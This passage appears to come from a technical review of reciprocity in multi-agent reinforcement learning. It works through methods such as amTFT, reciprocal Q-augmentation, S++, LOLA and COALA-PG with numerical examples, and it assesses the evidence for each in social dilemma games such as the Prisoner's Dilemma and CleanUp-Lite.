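Both kinds of imitator did better than selfish learners in Coins but worse than amTFT. Eccles and colleagues attribute amTFT's advantage to its switch, which makes the consequences of a theft easier to learn than an imitator's gradual changes in behaviour do.

An innovator gains 1 point by stealing a coin and loses 2 if the imitator steals one in return, so the imitator has to retaliate for more than half of all thefts to make stealing unprofitable. But in this version of Coins, a coin of a given colour appears only about once in 20 steps, and the hand-coded measure favours retaliation for only 13 steps after an isolated theft. The imitator may well have nothing to take in time unless one of the innovator's coins is already on the board. AmTFT doesn't have this problem, because it bases the length of its retaliation on how much the partner would lose.

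Eccles and colleagues suggest making the imitator's response more extreme by having it match the highest or lowest niceness the innovator has recently shown, instead of a discounted sum. They did not test this.

### When learned reciprocity should have the advantage

Eccles and colleagues argue that their method can work in three kinds of game that are difficult for amTFT. They did not run amTFT in Cleanup or Harvest, so their experiments show that imitators can succeed in those games, but not that a switch would fail.

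Rollouts need a simulator, and a usable one may not be available. Imitators learned to reciprocate in all three games without one. This is an advantage over rollouts but not over all switching methods, since one version of amTFT, and CCC with precomputed thresholds, can also play without rollouts. The niceness network still needs the innovator's observations and actions, so imitators could not use it in Fishery, where the partner is out of sight, although CCC works there.

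A game may also allow several ways to cooperate. To maximise total reward in Cleanup, some players should clean while others collect apples, but it does not matter who does which. Training on the summed reward may therefore produce cooperative policies that don't fit together, which breaks amTFT's assumption that cooperators are exchangeable. The guilt-prone agents of Hughes and colleagues did divide the work this way, with two of the five regularly doing most of the cleaning. In large groups, summed rewards can also teach a player to be lazy, because it earns credit for work that others do.

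These are good reasons to expect amTFT to struggle in Cleanup, but imitators do not handle a division of labour either. An imitator that collects apples while the innovator cleans is penalised for its much lower niceness score. The groups in the experiment cooperated by sharing the cleaning about equally, which may not be the most productive arrangement. Agapiou and colleagues state that, in a later version of the game, apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once. Reciprocity of any kind may be poorly suited to dividing up work. In CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports slightly lower total reward for an agent that switches to retaliation than for one that always cooperates.

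A fixed rule can still describe reciprocity in Cleanup if someone specifies what to count. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) tests groups of six agents with a seventh player that cleans only if enough of the others are cleaning. In one scenario a single cleaner is enough, and in another the seventh player helps only if the group always keeps two at the river. This rule needs no simulator and does not depend on which players do the cleaning.

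The remaining difficulty arises when cooperation is a matter of degree. An imitator can clean a little or a lot to match the innovator, while amTFT has only two policies. The fairly equal contributions in Cleanup fit this argument. But the agents built by Wang and colleagues and by Le Gléau and colleagues also cooperate by degrees, by mixing policies under a fixed rule.

The argument about multiple ways to cooperate is the best supported of the three, because it concerns a step in amTFT's training that is likely to go wrong. The other two apply mainly to amTFT's design. An agent could learn what to reciprocate, as an imitator does, and still respond by switching between policies. Eccles and colleagues propose this combination to make reciprocity both clear and usable in complex games. *Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* comes closer to it with an agent that leaves its reward unchanged, learns two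 policies as it plays, and switches between them by a fixed rule.

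## A fixed switch over policies learned during play

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues describe reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA), which they designed for an agent that can start with no trained policies and never sees its partner's rewards. The agent learns a cooperative and a hostile policy from its own rewards, and a fixed rule, modelled on the one in amTFT, switches between them. The switch got a selfish learner to cooperate in games where a partner can exploit a cooperator, but there is no good evidence that it helped in a game where the players mainly had to divide up work.

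### Predicting the partner's action

The agent first learns a model of its partner, which has three parts. At each step, an encoder uses the state and both players' actions to update a running summary of the game. A second network turns the summary into a probability distribution over a few numbers that describe the partner's current behavior, and the agent samples a set of these numbers. The third part, which Morri and colleagues call the conjecture, takes the sampled numbers, the current state and an action the agent is considering, and gives a probability for each action the partner might take.

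Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises sudden changes in the description between steps. The agent trains the model on unbroken stretches of play because a pattern such as retaliation appears only over several steps.

In these experiments, both players move at the same time, so the partner can't react to the agent's action in the same step. But the model can learn which actions tend to occur together. For example, if both players retaliate after the same incident, the agent's defections will often coincide with the partner's.

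### Swapping roles in the Q-function

RQA uses a Q-function that takes the state, the agent's own action and the partner's action, in that order. To estimate how the partner is doing, the agent uses the same Q-function with the two actions swapped:

Q_C = Q(s, a, b) + α_C Q(s, b̂, a)

Here a is the agent's action, b is the partner's, and b̂ is the action the model predicts for the partner. The second term is what the agent would earn if it did what the partner is about to do and the partner did a. The weight α_C sets how much this term counts. At a weight of 1, Q_C is a rough estimate of the two players' total reward.

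In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the model predicts that the partner will cooperate in a single round, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α_C, because both players would get 3. Defecting is worth 4 + 0α_C, because the agent would get 4 and a player in the partner's role would get nothing. Cooperating is better if α_C is above 1/3. If the model predicts defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4α_C and defecting is worth 1 + α_C, which gives the same threshold. Above 1/3, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does, so it is easy to exploit.

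For the hostile policy, the agent subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

Q_D = Q(s, a, b) − α_D Q(s, b̂, a)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the hostile policy defects, as an ordinary selfish policy would in a single round. The two policies differ in Stag Hunt, where two hunters get 4 points each, but a player who hunts alone gets −1 while the other forages for 3. If the partner hunts, a selfish policy does best by hunting too. For the hostile policy, hunting is then worth 4 − 4α_D and foraging 3 + α_D, so it forages if α_D is above 1/5, giving up 1 point to reduce the partner's score by 5.

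This calculation changes only how the agent trains its policies, so a designer can add it to any actor-critic method that learns a Q-function. An actor-critic method trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good its actions are. Morri and colleagues added the calculation to multi-agent soft actor-critic, which also rewards a policy for staying somewhat random.

### A cumulative-sum switch

The agent starts with its cooperative policy and keeps a running sum G of how far the partner's behaviour has fallen short:

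G = max(0, previous G + δ)

δ = Σ π_C(b′ | s) Q_C(s, a, b′) − Q_C(s, a, b)

The first part of δ is the value the agent would expect if its partner drew its action b′ from the agent's own cooperative policy, π_C. The second part is the value given the partner's actual action. When G passes a threshold, the agent sets G to zero and plays its hostile policy for K steps, ignoring shortfalls during those steps. It then cooperates again.

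The role-swapped term in Q_C depends on the partner's predicted action, not the actual one, so for a given prediction it is the same in both parts of δ and cancels out. The switch therefore depends only on how much the partner's action harmed the agent. Unlike amTFT's debit, it also counts harm that brings the partner no gain.

If π_C cooperates with probability 0.9 and only immediate rewards count, a cooperating agent in the same Prisoner's Dilemma expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. The agent gets 3 points if the partner cooperates, so δ is −0.3, and 0 points if the partner defects, so δ is 2.7. The threshold in this example is 4, and K is 3.

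| Step | Agent's policy | Partner | δ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperative | cooperates | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | cooperative | defects | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | cooperative | cooperates | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | cooperative | cooperates | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | cooperative | defects | 2.7 | 4.8, then reset to 0 |
| 6–8 | hostile | any action | not counted | 0 |
| 9 | cooperative | cooperates | −0.3 | 0 |

Because G cannot fall below zero, a partner can't save up credit by cooperating for a long time. Unlike a CCC agent, RQA in this example retaliates after two defections in quick succession, however good the partner's earlier record.

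Statisticians developed this kind of cumulative sum in the 1950s to detect drift in manufacturing processes. Their version usually subtracts a small allowance at every step, so that ordinary variation doesn't add up to an alarm. RQA's formula has no allowance. In the example, a partner who defected at random in 10% of rounds would be behaving just as the agent's own cooperative policy does. Yet after any one defection, that partner would have a 41% chance of defecting again within five steps, which is soon enough to trigger retaliation.

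If π_C always cooperates, a cooperating partner has a δ of exactly zero, so G never falls. Two defections then trigger retaliation even if they are a thousand rounds apart.

The threshold and K together determine whether a partner gains by cheating. Suppose a partner can defect n times before retaliation begins. It gains 1 point each time, then loses 2 points in each of K rounds of mutual defection. Ignoring discounting, the partner loses overall if K is more than n/2. A designer who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore also has to lengthen the retaliation.

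### Results between copies

Morri and colleagues first tested copies of the agent that used only the cooperative policy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Traveler's Dilemma, the copies quickly reached the highest possible total reward and stayed there. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player claims a number from 2 to 10. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the player who made it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Each player does better by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to claim 2.

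The comparison methods did worse, including QMIX, which trains agents on their summed reward. QMIX's failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma is surprising because the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each player's cooperation adds 2 points whatever the other does. A method trained on the sum should easily learn to cooperate here, so the failure may reflect how the researchers set up QMIX. RQA's lead over QMIX is therefore weaker evidence than RQA's near-perfect score.

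The copies also reached the best total when the researchers changed one player's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that player got 9 for exploiting the other, 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −4 for being exploited. Each player's estimate of the other's reward was now wrong, but the errors didn't change which action it should choose. By the earlier calculation, the player with the original payoffs cooperates if its weight is above 1/3, and the player with the changed payoffs cooperates if its weight is above 2/11, so any weight above 1/3 is enough for both.

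The weight matters as well as the order of the payoffs, though Morri and colleagues state that the payoffs only need to be in the same order for both players. If a player's own temptation payoff were 10 instead of 4, the order would not change, but the player would gain 7 points by exploiting a cooperator and would estimate that its partner lost only 3. It would then cooperate with a cooperator only if α_C were above 7/3.

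### A selfish learner as the partner

For a harder test, Morri and colleagues paired RQA with a selfish learner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of experience for several updates. Without a limit, repeated updates on the same data can change a policy far too much. PPO therefore divides an action's new probability by its old one to get a ratio r, and maximises the average of

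min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, and defecting had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than expected. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it above 0.6 doesn't improve the objective any further until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues' method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

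PPO is a capable opponent. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that PPO agents that learned separately could match or beat methods with a joint value function in a game where all agents share a goal. In Morri and colleagues' social dilemmas, however, PPO learners earned the lowest totals of any method, so the researchers chose PPO as the partner.

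The experiments used two versions of the switching agent. In the frozen version, the cooperative and hostile policies were trained in self-play beforehand and stayed fixed while the PPO learner adapted. In the concurrent version, the agent learned both policies while playing against the PPO learner. The table gives the two players' total reward per round near the end of training. The totals for the purely cooperative agent are the sum of the two players' separate averages.

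| Game | Highest possible | PPO with PPO | PPO with cooperative RQA | PPO with frozen switch | PPO with concurrent switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO learners always defect. Against the purely cooperative RQA agent, PPO earned 3.7 and the RQA agent only 0.7, which is consistent with PPO defecting in about three-quarters of rounds. With the switch, their combined score came within 0.01 of the maximum. Each round in which one player exploits the other lowers the combined score by 2 points, so exploitation can have occurred in at most about one round in 200.

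The concurrent result is the more impressive one. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already shown that a selfish learner can learn to cooperate with an amTFT agent whose policies are already trained. The concurrent RQA agent had no finished policies when the game began, so at first its partner faced an erratic mix of cooperative and hostile behavior. Only the switching rule stayed the same throughout, but that was enough for the partner to learn to cooperate.

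The switch matters less in Stag Hunt. Without it, the purely cooperative agent raised the total from 4 to 6.7, because the best reply to a reliable hunter is to hunt. The agent averaged 2.9 points and PPO 3.8, which is what they would earn if PPO hunted in nearly four-fifths of rounds. With the switch, PPO hunted in the remaining rounds too.

The Traveler's Dilemma results are less clear. The total in this game is always twice the lower claim, so the lower claim averaged 7 with two PPO learners, 9.65 with the frozen switch and 8.4 with the concurrent one. Morri and colleagues report totals of 14 ± 4 for the two PPO learners and 16.8 ± 2.9 for the concurrent switch, so the improvement is smaller than the variation in either result. The purely cooperative agent did no better than a second PPO learner, earning 4.9 to PPO's 8.5.

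The hostile policy may be part of the difficulty, because a small change in α_D around 1 can turn a mild punishment into the harshest one possible. If the partner claims 10 and the agent claims a lower number x, the agent gets x + 2 and the partner gets x − 2, so the hostile value is (x + 2) − α_D(x − 2). This is highest at x = 9 when α_D is below 1, which leaves the partner with 7 points, but at x = 2 when α_D is above 1, which leaves the partner with nothing.

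### CleanUp-Lite

The last test used CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). On a 4 × 5 grid, apples grow in an orchard along one side and dirt collects in a river along the other. A player earns 1 point for stepping onto an apple. Stepping onto dirt cleans it but earns nothing. A new patch of dirt appears with probability 0.35 per step. An apple appears with probability 1 if the river is clean, 2/3 if it has one patch of dirt, 1/3 if it has two, and 0 if it has three or more. The game starts with three patches of dirt and no apples.

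A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away. Under Meulemans and colleagues' rules, a zap in range succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the other player for five steps.

A lone player takes six steps to walk from the river to the orchard and back. About two new patches of dirt appear in that time, which cuts the chance of a new apple from 1 to about 1/3. So the pair would probably do best if one player stayed at the river and the other in the orchard, but the cleaner would then earn nothing.

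When the purely cooperative RQA agent played a copy of itself, the two earned the highest total of any method Morri and colleagues tested, and each earned about half. QMIX also earned a high total, but one player got most of it.

With PPO as the partner, the researchers tested only the concurrent version of the switch. They averaged results over five runs and the last ten episodes of training, except for zaps, which they counted throughout training.

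| | PPO with PPO | PPO with cooperative RQA | PPO with switching RQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 |
| Apples PPO collected | 40 ± 40 | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 |
| Dirt PPO cleaned | 160 ± 40 | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 |
| Zaps RQA attempted | – | 31,000 ± 18,000 | 60,000 ± 29,000 |
| Zaps that succeeded | – | 6,000 ± 5,000 | 12,000 ± 5,000 |

The purely cooperative agent had the highest average total, and the switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

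The welfare figures are too noisy to show this. The researchers don't define the ± values for this game, but their meaning makes little difference. The gap of 2 points between the two RQA agents is about 0.8 standard errors if the values are standard deviations, about one if they are 95% confidence intervals, and less than half of one if they are standard errors. Chance would often produce a gap that large. Even the purely cooperative agent's lead of 4 points over a second PPO learner could be due to chance. The results are compatible with the switch helping a little, hurting a little or making no difference.

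The increase in zaps is somewhat better supported, at about 1.9 standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations. Only about one zap in five succeeded. If the 90% success rate applied here too, most of the failed zaps must have come when the partner was out of range or already frozen, so the hostile policy wasted many of its steps. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents, which take account of how their partners learn, earned more and zapped less in this game than the methods they were compared with.

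### Exploitation and coordination

There is still good reason to expect retaliation to work less well in CleanUp-Lite. The difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and retaliation removes that gain. In a coordination problem, the difficulty is finding a joint plan that benefits both players. A partner can learn from retaliation that it did something wrong, but not what it should have done.

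A zap also harms the apple supply the agent is trying to protect. While the partner is frozen it cannot clean, so dirt builds up and fewer apples grow for either player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the pair loses some points in a round of retaliation, but the next round is unaffected.

The detector is another weak point. If the agent is cleaning while its partner picks apples, the partner may be free riding or doing its share of a sensible plan. RQA compares the partner's behaviour with the agent's own cooperative policy, which may favour cleaning, so it can count a useful division of labour as a shortfall in cooperation.

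But retaliation does help in some coordination problems. It raised the total in Morri and colleagues' Stag Hunt from 6.7 to 8. Tang and colleagues found a larger effect in a grid version with four agents. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters and brings 10 shared points, while a hare brings 1 point to whoever catches it. Most ordinary learners settled for hares. When agents could fine each other for actions that a trained detector rated as harmful, they learned to hunt stags, and their total reward was about 19, compared with close to zero when the detector was untrained.

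Each fine in that game took 0.4 points, so a player fined by all three others for catching a hare would lose 1.2 points, more than the hare was worth. The fine also left the player free to join the next hunt, which a zap would have prevented.

In Stag Hunt everybody should do the same thing, so the wrong action is easy to identify and the players only need enough confidence that others will hunt too. CleanUp-Lite requires players to do different things, and no single action is always wrong. Morri and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible for problems like CleanUp-Lite than for coordination in general, though their experiment can't confirm it. The concurrent switch also did worse than the frozen one in the Traveler's Dilemma, so some of its poor performance in CleanUp-Lite could come from having to learn both policies during play.

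### When the partner is not like the agent

The role-swapped term treats the partner as a copy of the agent with the same interests. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had already used this idea to make an agent considerate towards others. They trained a robot to share a room with a cat, where each could harm the other. The robot learned from its own injuries how bad a collision was. It then valued the cat's situation by constructing a state in which the two had swapped places and applying its own Q-function to that state. The more weight the robot gave to the cat, the less often it harmed the cat, although it took longer to learn how to survive.

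Bussmann and colleagues swap the players' positions, but RQA's formula swaps only their actions and leaves the state unchanged. This makes no difference in a matrix game, where the players have no positions. In CleanUp-Lite it can produce a meaningless estimate. Suppose the agent is at the river and its partner is in the orchard, about to step left onto an apple. The swapped term gives the value of the agent stepping left at the river, where there is no apple.

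Zapping is an exception because the distance between two players is the same from either side, so if the agent can hit its partner, the partner can hit the agent. Swapping only the actions is therefore enough to show that a zap hurts, while the benefit of most other moves depends on where a player stands. That may be one reason the hostile policy relied so heavily on zapping.

The partner's interests may also differ from the agent's. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. In Coins, an agent that judged its partner's interests by its own colour would get them backwards. Eccles and colleagues avoided this by swapping the colours by hand.

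*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to make such changes. The network alters the other player's view of the game just enough that the agent's own Q-function would choose the action the other player took. If the agent likes green pellets and the other player goes for red ones, the network learns to swap the two colours. The agent can then use its own Q-function to estimate the value of the altered view. This might let RQA handle partners with different goals, but *EMOTE* assumes that the other player follows a fixed policy, whereas RQA's partner keeps learning.

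In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma give a fixed weight, much like α_C, to the partner's expected outcome. They read that outcome from the payoff matrix, so they don't need to guess it. RQA is less accurate here because it is designed to work without the partner's rewards.

The runs with unequal payoffs were only mildly asymmetric, since the players still had the same actions and ranked the outcomes in the same order. Demir and colleagues also studied agents whose actions have different effects, but Morri and colleagues have not tested RQA in a game like that. They also have not tested the switch with unequal payoffs, because those runs used only the cooperative policy.

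RQA requires observations of the partner's actions, but it is less clear whether it also requires the partner's policy. Morri and colleagues state that the agent has no access to that policy, and the switch uses the agent's own policy instead. But their formula for training the policies averages over the partner's action probabilities. An agent that met an unfamiliar partner would have to estimate those probabilities, perhaps with its model of the partner.

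### More than two players

An agent with one partner has only one role to swap into, but with several it would need a prediction for each of them and a way to combine their estimated rewards. Bussmann and colleagues suggest taking the average, which would favour the group as a whole, or the minimum, which would favour whoever was worst off.

The calculation would also grow quickly with more partners. CleanUp-Lite has six actions, so the switch adds up six terms to calculate a shortfall. With four partners, the same formula would add up 6⁴ = 1,296 terms, one for each combination of actions. Tang and colleagues' detector avoids this by judging one player at a time, given what the others did, and it worked with 12 agents.

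Their agent decides how often to fine a partner by dividing the game into periods and checking after each one whether the partner has defected less. If six out of ten periods brought no improvement, it fines only 40% of later defections. This adjustment made almost no difference when copies of the agent played each other, because they soon stopped defecting. Without it, the agent kept giving up reward to fine a partner programmed always to defect, even though the fines achieved nothing.

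RQA's threshold and K never change, so it would keep retaliating against such a partner in the same way for the whole game. Morri and colleagues propose that a later version learn when to switch and for how long.

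## Agents that choose or discover reciprocity by learning

An agent that could learn when to retaliate, and for how long, might not need a fixed rule. A designer has to choose a rule's settings in advance, and settings that suit one game may fail in another. A fixed rule also treats every partner alike, so it gains nothing extra from a partner who would accept less.

Some researchers therefore give the agent a set of strategies and let it learn which one to follow. Others give it no strategy and let it learn how its behaviour affects the way its partners treat it later.

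### How S++ chooses a strategy

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S++, an algorithm that computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the description of a game before the first move. Some experts are equilibrium strategies, some try to bully the partner into an unequal arrangement, and one is a simple learner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative equilibrium needs a threat of retaliation, so S++ still uses reciprocity rules, but it learns when to follow them.

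It does this by comparing each expert's potential, the highest average payoff the expert could bring, with an aspiration level. S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration. It follows one of them for m rounds, then adjusts its aspiration:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds,

where λ is between 0 and 1. It chooses among the remaining experts by a satisficing rule, which settles for a good enough payoff instead of searching for the best one.

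Suppose S++ plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, its aspiration is 4 and λᵐ is 0.9. An expert that aims for steady mutual cooperation has a potential of only 3, so S++ ignores it and tries to bully its partner instead. The partner refuses, and both earn 1 point per round. After four such periods, the aspiration has fallen to 2.97 and S++ can try the cooperative expert. If the partner also cooperates, S++ earns 3 points per round. Its aspiration then stays below 3, so it has no reason to abandon cooperation.

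S++ behaves much like this in Chicken. It first tries to bully a copy of itself, then switches to fair, cooperative experts. It learns to give in to a program that always bullies, and it keeps bullying a weaker learner.

### S++ against other algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of game with two players and two actions each. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average and worst-case payoffs, in games of three lengths. The table gives some of the ranks for average payoff and the mean of all 18 ranks.

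| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean of all ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| S++ with simpler experts | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6.1 |
| EEE, another way of choosing experts | 11 | 8 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, generalised | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Pavlov | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |

The fixed rules fell behind in longer games, where other algorithms had time to adapt to their partners. Crandall and colleagues report that tit-for-tat and Pavlov did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but poorly in many of the other games. The results are therefore good evidence against using one rule in every kind of game, but weaker evidence against using it in a social dilemma.

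An algorithm can also rank high without being cooperative. Bully tied for first place in the longest games because many learners eventually accept the terms set by a partner that won't change its strategy. S++ succeeded partly by exploiting weaker partners.

### Playing with people

S++ cooperated with people about as often as people cooperated with each other, and both rates were low. The researchers suspected that S++ needed a way to communicate, so they built S#, which adds short messages. Each expert follows a recognisable plan, so S# can announce the plan, propose a deal or threaten to retaliate. It also prioritises experts that fit the partner's latest proposal.

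In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. The last study paired 66 people with each other or with S# in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell whether their partner was a person.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. People often defected after cooperation had begun, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and many broke promises they had made in their messages. S# usually kept its promises because its messages came from the plan it was following.

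These results suggest a cheap improvement to fixed-rule agents. An amTFT agent could announce why it is retaliating, much as L-TFT announces its punishments.

### Learning to shape a learner

An agent can also discover reciprocity without ready-made strategies if it takes its partner's learning into account, an approach called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues started this line of work in 2017 with LOLA, the learning method that Stastny and colleagues later tested alongside amTFT.

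An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. It adjusts its own parameters φ₁ to raise its expected reward J₁(φ₁, φ₂), where φ₂ are the partner's parameters. LOLA instead raises

J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂), with Δφ₂ = α × ∂J₂/∂φ₂.

Δφ₂ is the step, of size α, that the partner would take to raise its own reward. This step depends on φ₁ because the agent's responses determine what the partner gains by cooperating.

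A simplified donation game shows how this can produce reciprocity. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The partner cooperates with probability x, whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates with probability k after the partner defects and k + r after the partner cooperates, so r is its degree of reciprocity. On average, the agent earns 2x − (k + rx) per round and the partner earns 2(k + rx) − x.

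Suppose x is 0.2 and r is 0. An ordinary learner treats x as fixed, so it calculates that raising r would lower its payoff at a rate of 0.2, and it keeps r at 0. LOLA also accounts for the partner's next step, which changes x by α(2r − 1). With α = 0.1, x falls to 0.1 if r stays at 0, and raising r increases the new x at a rate of 0.2. This effect on x raises the agent's payoff at a rate of 0.4, while reciprocating lowers it at a rate of 0.1. The net gain is 0.3 per unit of r, so LOLA starts to reciprocate.

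LOLA needs a lot of information to make this calculation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that methods of this kind need the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts them with methods that learn from experience how their actions affect a partner's learning. M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), is one of these and looks further ahead than LOLA. It still observes both players' policies in matrix games and both players' rewards in Coins.

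### Learning-aware policy gradients

Meulemans and colleagues removed the need for such information during play. Their agent uses a recurrent neural network whose memory spans several episodes, so it can detect changes in a partner's behaviour as the partner learns. During training, it plays against naive learners, whose memory covers only the current episode and which update their policies between episodes.

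A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games before each update. An action in one game can therefore affect the partner's later behaviour in all B games. The researchers' method, COALA-PG, gives each action this credit:

credit = (1/B) × [reward in the rest of this game + reward in all B games of later episodes].

The policy gradient multiplies this credit by the gradient of the action's log-probability and adds up the results. Actions with higher credit become more likely.

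Suppose B is 10. In one game the agent gains 1 point by defecting, but its partner learns to cooperate less, so the agent loses 0.2 points in each of the next ten games, or 2 points in total. COALA-PG gives the defection a credit of (1 − 2)/10 = −0.1 and discourages it. The M-FOS update, as Meulemans and colleagues write it, does not divide the reward in the current game by B, so it would give the same defection a credit of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and encourage it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a group of agents trained with the M-FOS rule learned to defect, although the same network learned to cooperate when trained with COALA-PG.

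The agent doesn't need its partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule, but its partners must learn during training, over enough episodes for the agent to see the effects. In CleanUp-Lite, naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so the researchers had to handle them differently.

### Extortion and cooperation

When the learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners, they learned to extort them. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives the agent using it most of the benefit. In the donation game above, an agent could cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points per round and the partner earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The partner still does better than under mutual defection, where both earn 0.

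This is a stingy tit-for-tat that returns only four in five favours. The agent could return even fewer, because the partner gains by cooperating as long as the agent returns more than half of the partner's favours.

Two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they trained against each other. This fits Wolfe and Plotkin's formula. If each agent's degree of reciprocity is 0.8, the other gains by cooperating more, because 0.8 exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, 0.5. Agents that trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with agents like themselves, although nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

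In groups without naive learners, the agents defected. They could no longer observe a partner learning between episodes, so they had no evidence that reciprocity would change the partner's behaviour. A designer who leaves out the reciprocity rule may therefore still have to choose the right mixture of training partners.

LOLA can also produce extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they looked only a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. A new naive learner that trained against one of these policies gave in to the extortion.

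Meulemans and colleagues found that in CleanUp-Lite, agents that trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly than agents that used the comparison methods. With naive partners, the COALA-PG agents cleaned less than their share, but those partners still earned more than naive partners of the comparison agents did.

### A learning rule that another learner discovered

Lee and colleagues' DUOS learns the update rule itself. After each match, a network takes in the two players' moves and the agent's own rewards and payoff matrix, then adjusts the agent's probability of each action in each situation. The network stays fixed during play, while the agent it updates starts from a random policy.

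To train the network, the researchers simulated runs of 100 matches. In the first stage, 40% of the partners were copies, 40% were naive learners, 10% almost always cooperated, and 10% almost always defected. The researchers then added partners that had trained specifically to exploit DUOS.

DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies or parameters. The games included the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Coins. Lee and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with opponent shaping.

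DUOS also had the best results in self-play, but its training favoured this. When two copies played each other, each received the average of their scores as its training reward. This encourages cooperation between copies, much like the summed reward designers use for a hybrid agent's cooperative policy.

### The reciprocity gradient

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose partners follow fixed rules. LOLA's extra term would be zero because the partners don't learn, but the agent can still use its reputation to influence how they treat it.

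In each round of the game, a donor gives an amount a between 0 and 1. The donor loses ca points and the recipient gains ba points, where b is greater than c. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor for later donors to see. The agent learns how much to give and how to rate others, using only its own payoff as reward.

A larger gift can lead to a better rating, which can persuade the next donor to give more. To calculate the benefit, the agent multiplies the strengths of these effects. Suppose b is 10, c is 1 and the agent gives 0.1 more. In an invented example, a rating rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of giving, reputation rises by half as much as the rating, and the next donor gives 0.6 more for each unit of reputation. The next gift to the agent is then larger by

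0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

That gift is worth 0.24 points to the agent, more than the 0.1 it gave up. In a real game, the effects continue through other players' gifts and ratings. The reciprocity gradient adds up all these effects using backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter of a network affects its output.

This requires a model of every other player. The agent trains networks to predict the other players' gifts and ratings from public observations, then freezes these networks while it improves its own policies in simulated games. It has no access to the other players' parameters.

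### How well the gradient works

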